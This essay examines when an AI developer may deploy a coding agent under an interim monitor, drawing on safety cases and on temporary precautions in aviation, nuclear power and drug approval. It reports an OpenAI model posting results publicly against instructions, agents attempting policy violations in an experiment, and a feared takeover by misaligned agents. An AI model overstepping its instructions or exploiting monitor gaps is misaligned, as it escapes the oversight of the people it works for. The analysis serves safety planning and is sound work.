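A developer can sometimes limit the harm from a safeguard's gaps without finding them all. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) relies on a red team, a group that attacks the safeguard on the developer's behalf. The paper assumes that the red team's members are well resourced, motivated, and on average more competent than the novice criminals the safeguard is meant to stop. If the red team rarely succeeds, the novices should succeed even less often, whatever gaps remain.

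This only works for the danger the red team tested. The same safety case must also claim that the AI assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one particular route. If that claim is false, good results from the red team don't show that the assistant is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about severe failures that are hard to predict.

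The best reply is to rely less on knowing the gaps and more on restricting what the agent can access. An agent without access to the customer servers can't delete the customer database through any gap, known or unknown. The restriction could fail, but the company can test one barrier more thoroughly than it can imagine every kind of misbehaviour.

A developer should also count blocked attempts, because counting only completed harm makes a system look safer than it is. In one condition of an experiment in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but only 41% took effect because the environment blocked the others. The paper calls judging safety by outcomes the "guardrail fallacy". This mistake is dangerous with an interim safeguard because the model may try just as often where the safeguard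 has a gap.

### Do safeguards make people careless?

Even a safeguard that works may do less good than expected if people respond to it by taking more risks. Psychologists and economists call this risk compensation. In the strongest version of the theory, people aim for a fixed level of risk, so they tend to offset any protection they notice by taking more risks. If that were generally true, premise 2 would be very doubtful.

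Research on protective equipment gives the theory of risk compensation little support. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no evidence for the theory, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In one of those two, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker fitted to either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet wearers took more risks in laboratory tasks, although there was nothing for the helmet to protect them from.

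Studies of face masks show a similar split between the laboratory and real life. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent effect. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when another person wore a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. The field results probably deserve more weight, because most of the laboratory participants chose distances from characters on a screen, with no risk of infection.

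Driver assistance gives more cause for concern. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that drivers were 24% more likely to exceed the limit on limited-access highways with the assistance on. By a common formula, the extra speed alone raised their risk of a fatal crash by about 10%, though the study didn't account for possible benefits such as longer following distances. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covered only 10 drivers of a car that controlled both speed and steering, but its corrected figures show that they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month.

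A monitor for an AI agent seems more like driver assistance than like a helmet, because it takes over some of the watching, and people who have less to watch may stop watching altogether. Some evidence from users of AI agents supports this. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), one expert user said that a security warning "improved my overall sense of safety", and only 24% of users acknowledged the first security notice. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and users give it more freedom as they gain experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual, so some of them may be watching differently rather than less.

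Risk compensation can also occur without cancelling the benefit. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* considers a preventive drug that is 64% effective. If behaviour did not change, new infections among users would fall to 36% of their previous level. If exposure to the virus rose by 20%, they would still fall to 43%.

A safeguard that stops a fraction *e* of harm has no net benefit once risky activity grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*). For the drug this factor is about 2.8. For the interim monitor it is about 2.3, so total harm would rise if the developer, reassured by the monitor, ran more than 2.3 times as many sessions. A safeguard that stops only 20% of harm would lose its whole benefit if risky activity grew by 25%. False assurance is therefore most dangerous with the weakest safeguards, and a company that relies on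 a weak safeguard should check whether its engineers review less of the agent's work than before.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Premise 4 is easy to accept for ordinary service errors. If the agent breaks a test environment, the company rebuilds it from a copy and loses an afternoon. On Anthropic's scale for grading harm in Claude Code sessions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code, scores 10.

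Leaks are hard to reverse even when the response is fast. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one task only to the company's internal chat, but the model also submitted them to a public contest on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The leak did no serious harm because it revealed a faster way to train a small model, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted customers' medical records.

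*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that if introducing a technology is really an experiment, it must be possible in principle to stop it. But stopping a system only prevents further harm, so it must also be possible to reverse the harm already done. That requires someone to notice the harm in time, and an error the monitor misses can become permanent even if it was reversible at first. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and the agent corrupts a file in January, an engineer who discovers the damage in March can't restore the file.

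Deployment may also make the people responsible for correcting the system worse at doing so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that safety reviews ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct its errors. If the company's engineers stop reading logs because the agent summarises them, they will take longer to find its mistakes, including those that are easy to fix.

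An interim measure can be acceptable even where harm is irreversible. Every death in a driverless car is irreversible, but the case for introducing the cars early still holds, because people would also die during a delay and no single crash threatens the whole population. Irreversible harm is much harder to justify when it could be enormous and waiting would avoid it.

Learning from the first failure is a poor plan if that failure could be catastrophic, as with some feared AI harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) stresses identifying risks in advance because some of the harms could be irreversible or large-scale.

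For such harms, a monitor that catches 56% of attempts and sends an alert afterwards is no use as an interim measure. The interim measure would have to be as safe as the full one, as Anthropic's earlier policy required. It could, for example, deny the agent the access it would need to do the damage. Anthropic applies a milder form of this caution to auto mode by still advising users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

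### Will the upgrade come in time?

The safety case for misuse safeguards makes premise 5 easier to defend by shortening the forecast. The developer has to show that risk will stay below a threshold for the next month, and that it can correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards that threshold. It can then repeat the forecast instead of predicting a whole year.

A stronger monitor may take three months to build, so the developer needs some other correction it can make at short notice, such as cutting the number of sessions or switching the agent off. These steps get harder to take as people come to depend on the agent. Van de Poel describes a dilemma that David Collingridge first formulated, in which a technology is easy to change while its effects are uncertain, but is often too entrenched to change by the time they are clear.

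Promised upgrades often arrive late, so the company would do better to defend the weaker premise that it will cut back the deployment if the full measure isn't ready in time. This depends less on the engineers' schedule than on whether managers would switch off a popular tool in April.

### "If we wait, someone worse will go first"

A developer may accept every objection so far and still argue that waiting would make things worse. If a careful developer holds back, its users may go to a careless one, and the careful developer may lose money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. Anthropic once wrote a version of this reasoning into its safety policy. Amodei describes the wider dilemma in terms of countries. He writes that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

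The competition argument is a claim about the baseline, the harm that would occur if the developer waited, and a developer can check it with the same arithmetic. Suppose a careful developer would let through 4.4 harmful sessions in its million monthly sessions, while a rival with no monitor would let through 10 in the same million. If fewer than 44% of those sessions would move to the rival, waiting causes less harm than deploying now. If the rival's monitor is just as good, waiting can't cause more harm, however many users leave. A developer making the competition argument therefore needs evidence that users would switch in large numbers and that the rival's safeguards are clearly worse.

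The usual reply is that every rival can say the same. Two developers may each believe that they are the careful one and deploy early because they expect the other to. This is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer does better by deploying whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both waited.

The reply doesn't prove that any particular developer is wrong, since one of them may be more careful. But they can't all be more careful than their rivals, and their own word is weak evidence. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each company to verify its safety practices. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. If competition is the real obstacle, a developer should welcome such an agreement and be willing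 to say in advance which rivals would have to wait before it would wait too.

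## Safety cases for a temporary gap

So far the imagined company has only asserted the five premises of its argument for deploying now. Operators of nuclear reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft have to defend similar assertions in a safety case, and an AI developer can use the same method. Most safety cases describe a system whose owner thinks the safeguards are complete, but the company has to show that a system with known gaps is safe enough until a particular date.

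### Where safety cases come from

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. Regulations extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, and railways and armed forces also use them.

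A safety case requires the operator to explain why its own installation is safe, instead of only following a regulator's list of rules, which can fit badly. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a sensible-looking regulation on firefighting water that did less good than concentrating the water where it mattered. The flexibility of a safety case suits AI developers, who have few established standards to follow, but the lack of standards also makes it harder for an outsider to tell a good case from a bad one.

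### Claims, arguments and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a set of facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also has to include the context, which determines what the words in a claim mean, and any assumptions the argument depends on.

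People writing safety cases often leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. "The monitor flagged 70 of 100 planted sessions" is evidence, and "the monitor catches most harmful actions" is a claim. Getting from one to the other requires an argument that the planted sessions resemble real harm. Feakins and colleagues find this omission in a published AI safety case template, which supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence alone.

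Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, written for Britain's national research assessment, a University of York project first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly. Its industrial partners needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with methods for breaking down engineering goals. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the notation, most recently in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

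In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. Arrows lead down from the goal to a parallelogram, which holds the strategy for supporting it, and then to smaller goals. Each branch ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Rounded boxes at the side give the context.

Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and context boxes define the pump, routine use and adequate safety. The strategy is to deal with every hazard in the manufacturer's log, which lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection, so the top goal splits into three. Hawkins then repeats the process for each one until reaching evidence.

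### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks only so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer may reject a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a precaution costs £20,000 and prevents £15,000 of expected harm, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the employer would probably still have to take it because the cost isn't *grossly* disproportionate.

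The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to document all the options the operator considered and to justify the choice between them. Meeting a numerical safety target isn't enough if the operator could reasonably reduce the risk further. The imagined company's options include shorter sessions, fewer users, and leaving the agent off until the end of March. Showing that the first monitor is better than none would therefore do little to justify the company's choice among them.

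The regulator also says that wider strategic considerations should normally stay out of an ALARP argument. An operator can declare them separately, and the regulator may take them into account. By this standard, a developer could still argue that a careless rival will deploy first if it waits, but only as a reason to accept a higher risk, not as evidence that the risk is low.

ALARP works less well for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployment had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the possible harm were infinite, no precaution would be grossly disproportionate, and the test would forbid any deployment with such a risk.

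### A case for the coding agent

The company's top claim could be that "the coding agent is acceptably safe for internal use until 31 March with the first monitor." Every important term needs a definition. "The coding agent" means one model with a fixed set of tools, so a new model would need a new case. "Internal use" means programming work by the company's own engineers, away from the servers that customers depend on. "Acceptably safe" means that every identified risk is as low as reasonably practicable and that no session could do serious damage the company couldn't reverse. The case also assumes that use stays near its present level, about 330 sessions a week.

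| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered activity:** the monitor flags at least 60% of harmful single actions in time for someone to respond | The monitor flagged 70 of 100 planted sessions; records of response times | Real harm is harder to spot than planted harm |
| **Sessions started outside the main tool:** harm there is rare and reversible | Close reading of a random sample; a trial recovery from backups | The sample is too small |
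| **Harm spread over several steps:** one session can't do serious lasting damage | Exercises in which testers try to do such damage with the agent's permissions | Damage builds up across sessions |
| **Restrictions:** the agent can't reach customer servers, and every session ends after two hours | Access tests by someone outside the team; session logs | A manager grants an exception |
| **Date:** the agent stops after 31 March unless a named manager renews permission | Access keys that expire that day; a rehearsed shutdown | Renewal becomes a formality |

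The first sub-claim uses 60% rather than 70% because a score of 70 out of 100 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 60% to 78%.

Evidence about sessions started elsewhere is harder to get. If they make up a fifth of the total, the company has about 400 of them in six weeks. Even if staff read every one and found nothing wrong, they could only show that fewer than about 1 in 130 such sessions is harmful. Under ALARP, the company should also consider stopping the agent from starting outside the main tool. If this would only annoy a few engineers, the company should do it, and the gap would disappear. Hawkins thinks a safety case should influence the system in this way instead of only documenting it.

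The last sub-claim, about switching the agent off, can be true even if the full monitor is late. Time-limited permission has precedents in aviation, which sets repair deadlines for some broken equipment, and in nuclear power, where operators write separate justifications for temporary modifications that take a plant outside its normal rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects every safety case to state how long it is valid.

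### Defeaters and missing evidence

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, and Hawkins distinguishes two types. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent had reached a customer server. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the company might learn that the engineers who built the monitor also wrote the planted sessions. The monitor might still catch 60% of harmful actions, but the test would no longer be a good reason to believe it. The company should respond to the rebuttal by stopping the agent, and to the undercutting defeater by having someone else write new tests.

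Hawkins wants authors to look for defeaters at every stage of writing, before an independent reviewer does. In the insulin pump example, the authors find reports of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard missing from the log. They add it and plan a way for users to report new hazards, in case the log is still incomplete.

An assurance deficit is missing evidence that leaves a claim in doubt. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a demanding ideal: a safety case's authors have considered everything so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. An interim case can't meet this ideal because its authors already know they lack some information. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) offer a more practical approach that accepts some remaining doubts but requires the case's authors to record and assess them.

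The company can include its list of blind spots in the safety case as declared deficits. Each entry should state the harm the monitor can't detect, how bad it could be, how often it might happen (if known), which restriction limits it, who is responsible for it and when permission to tolerate it ends. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants potential weaknesses to appear somewhere prominent, such as the summary or main conclusions. In a GSN diagram, a small diamond under a goal shows that support for it is unfinished.

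### Why "the next version will fix it" isn't evidence

An upgrade plan can't make up for a deficit in the current safeguard, because a monitor deployed on 31 March can't flag anything in February. The plan can only affect how long the company relies on the first monitor. An expiry date is better evidence of how long that will be, because it ends the exposure whether or not the engineers finish on time.

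The safety engineer Tim Kelly calls a related mistake the "apologetic safety case". The developer admits that something doesn't work as intended but insists that it's acceptable for some other reason, and so avoids a redesign. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says its inspectors commonly find a similar fault, in which operators should have resolved a problem but instead defer it to a "forward action plan with uncertain timescales".

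The unfinished monitor can still provide evidence. If the team runs a prototype over the stored records of January's sessions and staff check what it flags, the company will learn about some of the harm the first monitor missed, even if the prototype never becomes a finished product.

### Cases that change in operation

A safety case that is sound when written can be wrong a month later. Tim Kelly and John McDermid argued in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that operators should keep a safety case as a "living argument", and used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to trace which claims a change would affect. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli later wrote about "dynamic safety cases", which operators update throughout a system's life.

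To make a case dynamic, its authors attach indicators to the claims and decide in advance which readings would invalidate them. Hawkins warns that without such monitoring, new evidence could invalidate a case while the system's users know nothing about it. If a claim fails, the operator may have to restrict the system or halt it while somebody works out the consequences. The company might set these thresholds:

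| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted sessions flagged | Below 60% | Halve the number of sessions and retest |
| Sessions per week | Above 400 | Block new sessions until the following week |
| Share of sessions started outside the main tool | Above 25% | Block those sessions |
| Agent reaches a customer server | Once | Switch the agent off that day |
| New model or new tool | Any | Keep it off until someone approves a revised case |
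| Date | 31 March | Access ends unless the named manager renews it |

A threshold for the monitor's catch rate is less reliable when the weekly test is small. Suppose the company plants 20 harmful sessions a week. If the monitor's true catch rate is still 70%, it will score below 60% by chance in about one week in nine. If the true rate has dropped to 50%, it will score below 60% in only about three weeks out of four. With 100 planted sessions, false alarms would drop to about 1 in 80 tests, and the test would detect the decline 97% of the time. But 100 a week is a lot for a company with 330 real sessions, and pooling five weeks of smaller tests would delay the warning.

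It helps to agree on the responses in the safety case before engineers come to rely on the agent, because anyone who later wants to keep it running has to justify an exception.

### The dispute over AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that developers of the most capable models could already write rudimentary safety cases, but called for research on when and how to update them after deployment. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposed that developers write safety cases at several milestones and use each one to revise their safety policies. Pistillo also proposed testing for "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Finding these could warn developers before a claim about the model's limits becomes false.

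According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases assume a stable design and known ways of failing, and AI agents have neither. The paper proposes reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. Templates would save the imagined company time, but they can make the work routine. Kelly warns about safety cases that contain a lot of detail but no convincing argument.

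Feakins and colleagues raise the more basic objection that safety cases from AI alignment researchers concentrate on the moment of deployment and neglect the rest of a system's life. They write that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the fact that test planes don't crash is only part of the argument. Their own example safety case, about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, has separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

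The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have a partial defence. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose framework influenced much of this work, deliberately limited it to deployment decisions and noted that developers could adapt it to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that some later papers discuss development, though they consider the discussion too brief. An AI developer may have little useful evidence from training anyway, since careful training doesn't yet guarantee a well-behaved model.

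A narrow safety case is reasonable for an interim measure if the company uses it only once, but risk accumulates with each renewal. If each quarter carried a 5% chance of a serious incident, every renewal might look acceptable alone, but the chance over a year would be nearly 19%. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has found a similar fault in nuclear safety cases, which sometimes take too little account of the cumulative effect of modifications. A renewal in April should therefore count the exposure since January and explain why the full monitor was not in place by the date set in the previous case.

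### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Hawkins quotes the review's conclusion that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss.

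Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base played no part in it, and very few knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer BAE Systems. Officials signed off the case during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open or inadequately mitigated, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230.

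Those open risks should worry anyone who plans to rely on declared deficits. Recording a gap protects people only if something depends on the record, such as a limit on use or a date when permission ends. Dates can also fail, as when the RAF regularly extended the Nimrod's retirement date while the ageing aircraft became harder to maintain.

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety". Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

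The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of the safety case method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson objects that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, and that they often write the case after the design is finished, too late to improve it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

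An interim safety case is especially vulnerable to this criticism. The imagined company wants to switch on its agent in January, and whoever writes the case knows that the managers want it to support that launch.

### Do safety cases work?

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", though Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, kept safety cases, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on their pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

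Some practitioners try to use confirmation bias to their advantage. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* explains that the software company asks its engineers to argue that a system is *unsafe* and then tries to eliminate each doubt. This is sensible but probably not enough, since *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites earlier research suggesting that a case free of such bias is extremely difficult or impossible to produce. The imagined company would still need a reviewer who gains nothing from a January launch.

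The evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is thin. Zotov writes that major accidents had kept recurring in the North Sea but ceased after safety cases became compulsory there. Wilkinson, reviewing Leveson's paper, also thinks the North Sea data count against her criticism. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes after Piper Alpha, and major accidents are rare enough that a period without one is weak evidence that safety cases work.

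Even researchers who work on safety cases are cautious about them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that people only ever write them at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They call the evidence that the method works "poor", because it is largely interviews, anecdotes and accounts of successful projects. They add that most safety activities lack good evidence because their effects are hard to measure, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

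For a mature technology, a detailed technical standard that every developer has to follow may well be better than a safety case, but AI monitors don't have one yet. The imagined company would probably be choosing between a short safety case and an informal decision in a meeting. The case is worth writing if it can change that decision, for example by leading the company to block sessions outside the main tool or delay the launch. If the agent would go live on the same day with the same permissions regardless of the findings, the company would be better off spending the time on the monitor.

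## Time limits and substitute precautions in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

The imagined company chose its own expiry date of 31 March, and its own manager would decide whether to renew permission. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers also operate with temporary safety gaps, but a regulator sets or approves the terms. Both the terms and the results vary widely.

### Flying with broken equipment

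A US airliner can't legally fly unless it is airworthy, and a single broken instrument can ground it. The exception is the minimum equipment list, which names the items an airline may fly without for a limited time. Any airworthiness item not on the list must work. *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that not every flight needs every item. An aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions can do without its de-icing equipment, and one that won't fly at night may not need a landing light.

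For each type of aircraft, a board of FAA inspectors and other specialists turns the manufacturer's proposal into a master list of equipment that may be broken when the aircraft flies. Each airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and an FAA inspector has to approve it. The FAA and the airline therefore decide what may be broken before anything breaks, when there is no pressure to get a full aircraft off the ground.

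Every item on the list belongs to one of four repair categories:

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated separately for each item | Only if the FAA agrees |
| B | 3 days | Airline may grant one, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Airline may grant one, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | Only if the FAA agrees |

These are calendar days, and the count starts the day after someone records the fault. If a pilot records a category B fault on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January. An airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can take away the power to do so from an airline that abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval.

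The list also attaches restrictions to each fault. Depending on the fault, the aircraft may be limited to flights in good visibility or barred from routes far from a diversion airport. In one of the FAA's examples, an aircraft whose distance-measuring equipment has failed must stay below about 24,000 feet. Mechanics may have to secure the broken part before departure, and pilots may have to follow extra procedures. The FAA rejects vague conditions such as "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", because they leave the crew to work out what is safe.

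Faults that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together, so the FAA wants airline staff to consider how they interact and what else might fail in flight. Supervisors also have to review how many repairs are outstanding on each aircraft, why any are late, and when they expect the work to be finished. The airline also needs a plan for parts and staff, but even a good plan doesn't give it more time to make the repairs.

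If the deadline passes, the airline may not fly the aircraft until it has made the repair. The FAA does not have to order this, because the exception has lapsed and the ordinary rule applies again. The guide describes how the system should work, not how often airlines break the rules, so it is better evidence of a good design than of good results. The list also covers only equipment that worked and then broke, so it does not protect against a design that was unsafe from the start, as on the Boeing 737 MAX.

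### Fire watches at nuclear plants

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to some electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and impaired the reactor's cooling. *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rules that followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, required older plants to protect at least one of the two sets of cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown, and put similar conditions in the licences of newer plants. A plant could enclose one set in a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours. If it had fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment, it could instead use a one-hour barrier or separate the two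 sets by more than 20 feet, with nothing combustible in between.

When a fire barrier or sprinkler at a nuclear plant is out of order, the operator must take a "compensatory measure" until it is repaired. This is usually a fire watch, a trained person who looks for hazards and early signs of fire and raises the alarm. Some fire watches stay in one place and others patrol, often hourly. The NRC's *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)* explains that each plant's approved fire programme specifies the measure for common faults, so the operator can start it immediately without asking permission. The system resembles aviation's in these respects, but the NRC's rules don't set a number of days for the repair.

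A fire watch is a poor substitute for a barrier because it can't hold back flames. If no detector is working, a fire that starts just after an hourly patrol leaves could burn for most of an hour before anyone sees it, and by then a one-hour barrier would be near its limit. The NRC accepts that a fire watch alone usually isn't enough where the fault could prevent a safe shutdown.

Plants can also weaken the substitute precaution. According to a petition summarised in NRC's *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures*, inspectors at the Waterford plant found in 1995 that workers had rewritten the procedures so that a "continuous" fire watch meant someone looking in every 15 to 20 minutes.

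Some of these temporary measures lasted for years. One plant that GAO visited had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. Many other plants introduced fire watches after tests showed that two common cable wraps, Thermo-Lag and Hemyc, didn't resist fire for as long as they should. Browns Ferry also relied on patrols because of Thermo-Lag, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

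The plants were only partly responsible for the delay. Thermo-Lag had passed its manufacturer's tests, and the NRC's inspector general found in 1992 that the NRC and the plants had accepted results that turned out to be falsified. Small-scale tests raised doubts about Hemyc in 1993, but the NRC took more than ten years to complete large-scale tests and tell plants to fix the problem.

It was also hard to know how common such long waits were. Inspectors based at each plant knew which measures were in place there, but the NRC had no central database of them, and its headquarters rarely reviewed the information.

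### The time limit the NRC refused to set

In 2008 GAO recommended that the NRC define how long a plant could rely on a compensatory measure. The NRC replied that long reliance was "not ideal" but did not "introduce a safety concern" (NRC 2008). According to the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, the NRC essentially disagreed with the recommendation and considered it closed by April 2009.

The NRC expected plants to finish repairs at the first opportunity, typically the next refuelling shutdown. It also agreed with an industry research institute to classify any measure older than 18 months as "long-term". The label helped the NRC track the problem but didn't oblige anyone to act. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) reports that the number of plant areas relying on long-term measures rose between June and December 2011.

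In 2017 David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, two campaign groups, petitioned the NRC to set a legal time limit on compensatory measures. The NRC refused in 2020. It argued that a weakness in one layer of protection doesn't leave a reactor unprotected, because plants try to prevent fires, put them out quickly, and keep a safe shutdown possible if a fire spreads. It added that an operator who fails to carry out a required compensatory measure violates the plant's licence.

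Licences do require the patrol, but not the repair. NRC rules separately require operators to correct faults "promptly", but they set no number of days, so an inspector has to argue in each case that the delay has become too long. Some plants did have fixed deadlines for certain problems, and the NRC said it would *consider* enforcement if a plant missed one.

The argument from layers of protection is stronger. By 2012, no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely, so the temporary measures were unlikely to be creating a large and immediate danger. By the rule of three, however, 37 years without such a fire are compatible with a true national rate as high as about one every 12 years. The record also covers every plant, so it is weaker evidence about the ones with defective barriers.

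From 2004 the NRC allowed plants to adopt newer fire rules based on an analysis of each plant's risks, and the NRC and the industry promised significant safety gains from the change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When NOT Ready* answers the claim that long delays were harmless by arguing that those gains also measure the extra risk the public bears until the change is complete: "Safety IOUs, no matter how large, protect no one." The same reasoning applies to any interim measure, so a developer can't consistently claim that its new monitor will be a great improvement and that waiting for it adds almost no risk.

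Some temporary measures ended without the promised repair. By April 2012 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions and similar deviations from its original fire rules. Some plants with defective wrap received them after showing that other safety features compensated for the defect. Others moved to the newer rules. GAO found that one of these plants had kept degraded wrap and added detectors that sense overheating cables before they smoke. This may well be as safe as new wrap and a better use of money, but an outsider who saw only that the fire watches had ended would wrongly assume that the plant had replaced the wrap.

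### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases since 1992, when the AIDS crisis had made delay very harmful. The agency bases this approval on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, that it considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life.

In return, the manufacturer has to run a confirmatory trial within a time frame the FDA sets. Until then, the label has to state that the drug's clinical benefit is not established, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the manufacturer doesn't meet the requirements, the FDA may take the drug off the market.

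The programme has brought some very good drugs to patients early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* cites pembrolizumab, for melanoma and lung cancer, and trastuzumab deruxtecan, for breast cancer. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, the FDA had converted 139 accelerated approvals (50%) to regular approval by the end of 2021, after a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 (12%) had been withdrawn, and the rest were still pending.

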